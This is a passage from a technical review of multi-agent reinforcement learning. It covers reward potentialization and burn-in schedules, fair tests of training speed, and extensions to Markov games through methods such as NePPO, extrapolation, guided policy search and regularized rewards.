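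One of the baselines switched from the helper reward to the true reward halfway through training, which makes it a burn-in. Yang and colleagues report that such a switch can destabilise learning, especially for methods that learn value estimates, which agrees with the earlier argument about outdated estimates. But the helper reward was deliberately misleading, and the agents shared one goal in both phases, so a burn-in on a potential might do better or worse.

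With separate policies, an agent doesn't have to unlearn anything. But each step takes more computation, because an agent with one helper reward has to train three policies instead of one. A comparison that counts only environment steps leaves out this extra computation.

### What a fair test of speed needs

A test of whether training on a potential game first speeds up learning in a set of games should give every agent the same total amount of training, $T$, and use the potential game's rewards for the first $T_1$ of it. Setting $T_1 = 0$ gives direct training on the original rewards, and $T_1 = T$ gives training on the potential game alone. Agents should keep the same network when the rewards change, so that the results include any loss of plasticity from the first phase.

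Comparisons of training time can easily leave out the first phase. Chen and colleagues trained agents on small Lux maps and then on large ones, where they reached a 90% win rate after another one to two million episodes. Agents that started from scratch on large maps won 20% of their games after 1.6 million episodes. This helps someone who already has the small-map agents, but anyone else has to count the earlier training too. The agents took about 5 million episodes to show their first signs of coordination. Small maps run 2.5 times as fast, so that many small-map episodes would take as long to simulate as 2 million on large maps.

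The total should also include the plays or computing time needed to build the first-phase rewards. A game with five agents and ten actions each has 100,000 joint actions. If the original rewards are noisy and the designer needs 100 samples of each joint action, potentialization uses 10 million plays before training starts. If the designer already knows the original rewards, building the first-phase rewards takes only computing time, and the test should compare the methods on total computing time.

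The test should also include several values of $T_1$, such as 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the total, because a burn-in that is too short may have no effect and one that is too long leaves agents with strong preferences to unlearn. The designer should choose the best length on one set of games and measure its benefit on another, since otherwise the best of several burn-in runs on each game would be compared with a single run of direct training. The designer should also tune the step size for direct training, because rescaling alone can make the potentialized games converge faster. If the learning rate restarts at the switch, it should restart at the same point in direct training.

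Progress should be measured by regret in the original game. For agent $i$, this is

$$\max_k u_i(k,\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi),$$

the most it could gain by changing its behaviour alone. After a burn-in, the convergence criterion that Lakheshar and Rezagholi used can be badly wrong. In the mixture of matching pennies with a bonus, suppose the agents train on the exact potential until they meet that criterion, and the designer then restores the original rewards, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agents now prefer A so strongly that their probabilities hardly move for more than 1,600 steps. After 1,000 of these they count as converged again, even though the column agent could gain 0.6 by switching to B.

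Speed can sensibly be defined as the time until every agent's regret falls below a threshold and stays there. It has to stay there because agents on a cycle can pass close to an equilibrium and leave again. The test should also report the agents' original rewards, since Devlin and Kudenko's agents with poorly shaped rewards had low regret and settled quickly on the inferior outcome.

Finally, it needs enough runs. In Devlin and Kudenko's game, unshaped agents reach the best outcome in 72% of runs, so three runs would all reach it 37% of the time, making these agents look exactly as reliable as the well-shaped ones. With 100 runs, the standard error on the 72% is about 4.5 percentage points, small enough to tell the two apart.

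## Can the method work in many-step environments, and is a switch needed there?

Lakheshar and Rezagholi tested potentialization only on matrix games, which give every joint action a fixed reward. Most applications of reinforcement learning are Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their joint actions change the state of the environment. Potentialization does not apply directly to these games. A recent method learns a shared potential for them, but it uses the original rewards throughout training, so it doesn't need to switch to them later.

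### Why the matrix construction does not carry over

An agent in a Markov game follows a policy, which sets the probability of each action in every state. A designer could treat each policy as a single action and potentialize the resulting matrix game, but the matrix would be far too large. Two agents on a five-by-five grid can occupy 625 combinations of squares. With four moves available in every state, each agent has $4^{625}$ policies that don't randomise, a number with 377 digits.

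Potentializing the rewards in each state separately takes much less computation. The agents then share a single reward in every state, so they learn a common-interest game, but that game can leave out what matters in the original. Suppose one room pays every agent 10 per step, another pays nothing, and the agents' actions decide only which room they enter next. Within a room, no agent can change its immediate reward, so potentialization sets all the rewards to zero, and the agents lose their reason to prefer the better room. Rewards that don't depend on the agents' actions don't affect the equilibria of a matrix game, but they can affect those of a Markov game, where actions influence which state comes next.

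Lakheshar and Rezagholi suggest potentializing the continuation games, which take the future into account. In the continuation game at state $s$, the joint action $a$ is worth

$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s',\pi)$$

to agent $i$. Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that $s'$ comes next. $V_i(s',\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from $s'$ onwards if everyone follows the policies $\pi$.

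The difficulty is that $\pi$ changes as the agents learn. Suppose either of two agents can stop the game, which gives both 4, or they can go on together to the stag hunt described earlier, where they get 6 each for hunting the stag and 2 each for hunting hares. If they currently hunt hares, going on is worth only 2 to each, so a potential built at this point rewards stopping. A potential built after they had learned to hunt the stag would reward going on. But agents that follow the first potential stop at once and never practise the hunt.

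The designer could recompute the potential during training, but the shared reward would then keep changing, and the proof that agents settle assumes a fixed reward. In a game with a fixed last step, the designer could instead work backwards by computing the potential for the last step, finding the equilibrium that the agents would learn there, and using the rewards at that equilibrium to value the step before. This requires complete knowledge of the rewards and transitions, and comes close to solving the game without any learning.

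It is also unclear how agents should use the new rewards, because a potential for a continuation game already includes future rewards. If agents summed it over time, as they do with ordinary rewards, they would count future rewards more than once.

### Potentials for whole policies

A more natural extension defines the potential on policies. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a game a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi_s(\pi)$ such that, for every starting state $s$ and every change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ in which only agent $i$ changes its policy,

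$$V_i(s,\pi') - V_i(s,\pi) = \Phi_s(\pi') - \Phi_s(\pi).$$

This is the definition of an exact potential, with long-run values in place of immediate rewards. Leonardos and colleagues show that this condition can fail even when the rewards in every state form a potential game.

Their first counterexample has two states. One agent gets 2 per step in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and the other agent gets the reverse. The state changes whenever the agents' actions differ. The rewards within each state are constant, so each state is trivially a potential game. But over many steps, the agents are playing matching pennies. In state 0, the first agent wants the actions to match and the second wants them to differ. The game has no equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, whereas every Markov potential game has one.

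In a second counterexample, the agents' interests are largely aligned. They coordinate in one state and stay there only if both choose a particular action. Each agent's policy affects how long they stay in that state, so the agent can influence a term in its own value that it could not influence in a matrix game. The game therefore has no exact potential, though Leonardos and colleagues report that it has an ordinal one.

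Conversely, a game can be a Markov potential game even if the agents have opposed rewards in one state. In one example, each agent receives the other's reward one step later, scaled up to cancel the discounting, so both agents get the same total discounted reward over the two steps.

If every state is a potential game and the agents' actions don't affect the transitions, the whole game is a Markov potential game. This is also true if all agents receive the same reward in every state. Potentializing each state separately meets this second condition, so learners would have a good chance of settling, but they might settle on something irrelevant to the original game.

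In a Markov potential game, agents can train on their own rewards. Each agent's policy gradient equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to its policy, so independent learners together perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$. Leonardos and colleagues prove that they come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with exact gradients, or $1/\varepsilon^6$ with gradients estimated from samples. Halving the error takes 4 times as many updates with exact gradients and 64 times as many with estimated ones. The constants are also very large. With exact gradients and a discount factor of 0.99, one factor in the bound is ten billion. The result guarantees only that the agents pass through an approximate equilibrium at some point during training.

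### Measuring the distance from a potential game

Few realistic games satisfy the definition exactly. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, therefore allow an error. They define $\alpha$ as the smallest number for which some function $\Phi$ satisfies

$$\Big|\big[V_i(s,\pi') - V_i(s,\pi)\big] - \big[\Phi_s(\pi') - \Phi_s(\pi)\big]\Big| \le \alpha$$

for every starting state and every such change. The error $\alpha$ is thus the most by which the potential can misstate what an agent gains by changing its policy alone. It extends to Markov games the distance that Candogan and colleagues used for matrix games. If the agents maximise $\Phi$, none of them can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating.

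Guo and colleagues prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such a function, but $\alpha$ can be too large for this to be useful. Take the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose the agents always match in state 1, so they never leave it. Starting from state 0, the first agent gains 18 by making the actions match there, and the second gains 18 by making them differ. If they take turns doing this, they return to their original actions after four moves. Their gains sum to 72, while the changes in any potential sum to zero, so the potential must be wrong by at least 18 on one of the moves. No agent can earn more than 20 in this game, so a guarantee with an error of 18 is nearly useless.

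The definition is more informative for games close to common interest. If each agent's reward is a common reward plus a private part no larger than $\kappa$, Guo and colleagues show that $\alpha$ is at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ this bound is 20, which is more than the 10 that an agent getting at most 1 per step can earn in total. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. If $\Phi$ is the discounted sum of the common reward, the private part changes an agent's value by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ under any policy, so $\alpha$ is at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 here. For congestion games whose state depends on how heavily the agents use each resource, Guo and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks as the number of agents grows, provided each agent's share of the traffic also shrinks.

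Computing $\alpha$ for a particular game is hard. Guo and colleagues write an upper bound on $\alpha$ as a linear program with infinitely many constraints, one for every possible policy change, and solve a small example numerically.

They also study agents that train directly on their original rewards by a form of policy gradient. With $n$ agents and $T$ updates, their bounds on the agents' average regret are roots of an expression of the form

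$$\frac{C}{T} + n^2\alpha,$$

multiplied by further constants. Longer training reduces the first term but not the second. The agents don't need to know $\Phi$ for this to hold, so if $\alpha$ is small enough, training on the original rewards already comes with a guarantee, and there is less reason for a burn-in.

### Learning the potential during training

Near-Potential Policy Optimization, or NePPO, is the closest existing method to potentialization for Markov games. In *NePPO*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) observe that a potential doesn't have to be accurate for all policies. It only has to lead the agents to policies from which none would gain much true reward by deviating.

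The method starts with a guess for the potential. All agents train on it as a shared reward until they reach an equilibrium, which can be written $\pi^\Phi$. Each agent in turn then learns its best response under its original reward while the others keep following $\pi^\Phi$. Let $b_i$ be this best response and $J_i$ agent $i$'s expected original reward. NePPO computes

$$F_i(\Phi) = \underbrace{J_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}^\Phi) - J_i(\pi^\Phi)}_{\text{gain in true reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Phi(\pi^\Phi) - \Phi(b_i, \pi_{-i}^\Phi)}_{\text{loss in potential}}$$

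and adjusts the potential to reduce the largest $F_i$ among the agents.

The first part is the agent's regret at $\pi^\Phi$. The second can't be negative, because no agent can raise the potential by leaving an equilibrium of the common-interest game. So if every $F_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$, every agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ too. This is the main theorem of Kalanther and colleagues, and it holds for any game, including those without a potential.

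Multiplying $\Phi$ by a small positive number leaves its equilibria unchanged and makes the second part of $F_i$, the loss in potential, as small as one likes. If the designer allowed all possible potentials, minimising the objective would therefore amount to minimising regret. The potential would serve mainly as a way to search among joint policies, and the choice of which potentials to allow would determine which of them NePPO can search.

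### What NePPO achieved

The first test is a game with two actions each:

| | Column: $B_1$ | Column: $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: $A_1$** | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **Row: $A_2$** | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

Kalanther and colleagues allow only potentials of the form $wJ_1 + (1-w)J_2$, a weighted average of the two agents' rewards. If $w$ is strictly between 0.6 and 1, the only equilibrium of the common-interest game is $(A_1, B_1)$, which is also the equilibrium of the original game. NePPO found a weight of about 0.75. They compare it with MAPPO, a method for cooperative teams that maximised the agents' total reward in their tests. MAPPO reached $(A_2, B_1)$, where the row agent could gain 0.5 by changing its action. The total reward there is 2.25, compared with 2 at the equilibrium, so NePPO had lower regret than MAPPO but also a lower total reward.

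This game isn't a test of cycling. The row agent always does better with $A_1$, so ordinary learners have no trouble with it, and potentialization would preserve its equilibrium as well. Harder cases come from a family of games with a parameter $c$ that runs from 0, which gives the game above, to 1, which gives matching pennies. When $c$ exceeds 1/3, the four joint actions form an improvement cycle. The table gives the larger of the two agents' regrets after training with NePPO, MAPPO and IPPO, in which each agent learns independently from its own reward:

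| | $c=0$ | $c=0.2$ | $c=0.4$ | $c=0.6$ | $c=0.8$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NePPO** | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| **IPPO** | 0.000 | 0.000 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | 0.011 |
| **MAPPO** | 0.500 | 0.800 | 1.100 | 1.400 | 1.700 | not applicable |

The potentials in this second test are different. If $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of $A_2$ and $B_2$, the shared reward is

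$$\Phi(x,y) = -(x-p)^2 - (y-q)^2,$$

and NePPO adjusts $p$ and $q$. The agents maximise this reward by playing exactly $x = p$ and $y = q$, so NePPO is searching directly for a pair of probabilities with low regret. That explains how it can find equilibria in which the agents randomise. A potential that assigns a number to each joint action, as in the first test, always has a maximum at which nobody randomises.

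It also helps explain the small regrets that remain. Near an equilibrium in which both agents randomise, an agent's best response is usually to always play one action. The distance between that best response and $p$ or $q$ then adds to the objective even though the regret is close to zero. Minimising the objective exactly would leave regrets of about 0.034, 0.043 and 0.022 for $c$ equal to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Most of the reported regret in these three games therefore comes from the objective, and more training would not remove it.

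The most demanding test is Simple World Comm, which has six agents. The heroes collect food and try to avoid being tagged by adversaries. A lead adversary can see all the heroes and send messages to the other adversaries. The potential is again a weighted average of the agents' rewards, but a small neural network sets the weights according to the state. The largest regret of any agent was 11.14 with NePPO, 23.90 with IPPO and 51.78 with MAPPO.

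NePPO clearly did best, but the comparison has limitations. Kalanther and colleagues estimated regret by training one agent at a time against the others' fixed policies. If that training missed the best response, the true regret is higher. They don't report how much the results varied between runs, and a regret of 11.14 is hard to interpret without knowing how much reward the agents earned. NePPO also minimises a quantity that includes regret, while MAPPO has a different objective.

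### No later switch, but a lot of computation

With a burn-in, the designer learns how well the first-phase rewards suited the original game only after restoring the original rewards. NePPO measures this in every round, using best responses, and corrects the potential accordingly. The policies it returns have already been tested against the original rewards, so no switch is needed. A switch could even do harm, because in the games with $c$ between 0.4 and 0.8, agents that then trained with IPPO could easily start cycling again.

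This checking takes a lot of computation. NePPO can't easily differentiate its objective, because $\pi^\Phi$ and the best responses are themselves results of training. Instead, it changes the potential's parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two values of the objective. For each comparison, it has to train the agents jointly on two shared rewards and find two best responses per agent. With six agents, even one update per policy each time, as in Simple World Comm, adds up to 24 policy updates per round (12 in joint training and 12 for the best responses), compared with 6 for IPPO. The published learning curves plot regret against training steps, so they don't show which method is faster for the same amount of computing.

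Kalanther and colleagues have no proof that NePPO converges. Their theorem guarantees low regret if the objective is small, but the search may get stuck, and the permitted potentials may not include a good one. Both training procedures inside the loop are also approximate. In Simple World Comm, regret rose at first and began to fall only after these procedures had improved.

### Extrapolation in harmonic games

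Other methods keep the original rewards and change how the agents learn from them. Extrapolation is one of the simplest. Each agent first takes a trial step based on what its actions would currently earn. It then returns to its starting point and updates its behaviour using what its actions would earn at the trial point.

In matching pennies with stakes of 1, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*, show that a simple gradient learner with step size $\eta$ multiplies its squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + 16\eta^2$ at each update. The agents spiral outwards until they are cycling between pure actions. With a full trial step, the same calculation gives a factor of

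$$(1 - 16\eta^2)^2 + 16\eta^2 = 1 - 16\eta^2 + 256\eta^4.$$

For a step size of 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% per update without the trial step and shrinks by almost 4% with it.

Legacci and colleagues prove that extrapolation leads to a Nash equilibrium in every harmonic game, with any number of agents, if the step sizes are small enough. Their definition of harmonic is wider than the one given earlier because each action can have its own positive weight. The weighted gains from moving towards and away from each joint action must sum to zero.

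Under the wider definition, the earlier mixture of matching pennies with a bonus of 0.5 is harmonic. The weights are 2 and 1.5 for the row agent's actions A and B, and 2 and 2.5 for the column agent's. These are also the exponents in the product that the replicator equation keeps constant. Because the game is harmonic, agents that extrapolate converge to equilibrium when they train on the original rewards alone, whereas a burn-in on the closest exact potential put replicator learners on a much wider orbit.

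Suitable weights exist for every two-agent, two-action game in which the four joint actions form a cycle of strict improvements. At each joint action, the weighted gain from the move into it must equal the weighted gain from the move out of it, and all four conditions can always be met at once. The theorem therefore also covers the games with $c$ equal to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in which IPPO failed to converge.

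Larger games usually aren't harmonic even with weights, and the theorem doesn't cover games that mix cycles with strict equilibria. The theorem also applies only to matrix games, and it assumes that each agent knows the average reward each of its actions would earn against the others' current behaviour. Extending it to agents that observe only the rewards of the actions they take would require a different proof. Legacci and colleagues conjecture that convergence is exponentially fast but don't prove it.

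### Pulling the agents towards a guide

Guided policy search does change the rewards, but only by adding a term to the original ones. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, penalise each agent for departing from a reference policy, the guide. If agent $i$ takes action $u_i$ and the guide recommends $\check u_i$, the agent's cost rises by

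$$\rho\,\lVert u_i - \check u_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the pull.

Policy gradient can cycle even in linear-quadratic games, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and actions, and costs are quadratic. Li and colleagues prove that in these games, if $\rho$ is large enough, agents that start close to an equilibrium of the altered game converge to it exponentially fast. The guide has to keep the system stable, but it doesn't have to be an equilibrium.

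Up to an error term, the altered equilibrium is a weighted average of the guide and the original equilibrium, with weight $\rho/(1+\rho)$ on the guide and $1/(1+\rho)$ on the original equilibrium. In an example with two agents, learning cycled without guidance, but a $\rho$ of only 0.001 stopped the cycling, even with a deliberately flawed guide. The agents ended up close to the original equilibrium, while a larger $\rho$ took them further from it.

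Li and colleagues suggest reducing $\rho$ periodically so that the agents can improve on an imperfect guide. If $\rho$ eventually reaches zero, this is a burn-in with a gradual switch. Judging by their example, this would fail if learning on the original costs is unstable near the equilibrium, because the cycle would return once $\rho$ became too small. In that case, it would be better to keep a small amount of guidance permanently.

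For nonlinear games, the method approximates the game around the agents' current behaviour by a linear-quadratic one, looking 10 or 20 steps ahead, and uses that game's equilibrium as the guide. This requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. Li and colleagues tested the method on three vehicles merging into one lane and on six basketball players taking up positions. In both tests, it reached high total reward faster than IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, another multi-agent method, even counting the time spent computing the guide. These are among the better results on speed, but total reward doesn't measure whether an agent could still gain by deviating.

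### Altered rewards that fade by themselves

A related method repeatedly moves the reference policy, so that the bias disappears. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, describe it first for zero-sum games with two agents. If agent $i$ plays action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i)$, and a reference policy does so with probability $\mu_i(a_i)$, its altered reward is

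$$r_i(a) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\mu_i(a_i)} + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\mu_j(a_j)},$$

where $j$ is the other agent and $\beta$ is a positive number. An agent thus pays for using an action more often than the reference policy does, and the last term keeps the game zero-sum.

With a fixed reference policy, the agents stop cycling and converge to the equilibrium of the altered game, which generally differs from that of the original. That equilibrium becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats. If the agents' behaviour no longer changes between rounds, their policy $\pi$ equals the reference policy $\mu$ and both logarithms are zero. The agents are then at an equilibrium of the original rewards, so no separate switch is needed.

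In matching pennies with rewards of 0 and 1, a $\beta$ of 0.5 cuts a small distance from equilibrium by about 30% per round. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 cuts it by about 63% per round, but also slows learning within each round.

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for monotone games, a class that includes two-agent zero-sum games and networks of them. The proof requires that every equilibrium use all actions, though they conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. The theorem does not cover general games that mix common and competing interests.

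Their experiments bear on whether the altered rewards should ever disappear completely. In Leduc poker, a small poker game, they kept the reference policy fixed and reduced $\beta$ from 1 to various final values, including zero. They got the best result by stopping at 0.05, where the two players' regrets totaled 0.10, and they warn that learning may diverge at low values. When they moved the reference policy instead, they could keep $\beta$ high. They also made each change gradual by blending the new altered reward with the previous one over half of each round.

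DeepNash applied the same loop on a much larger scale to Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces. It learned entirely by playing against itself and reached the level of human experts, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The evidence that it approaches an equilibrium is empirical, because the theorem doesn't cover games where good play leaves some moves unused, and Stratego is almost certainly one of them. Stratego is zero-sum, so its agents have no common interest that a burn-in could teach them first.
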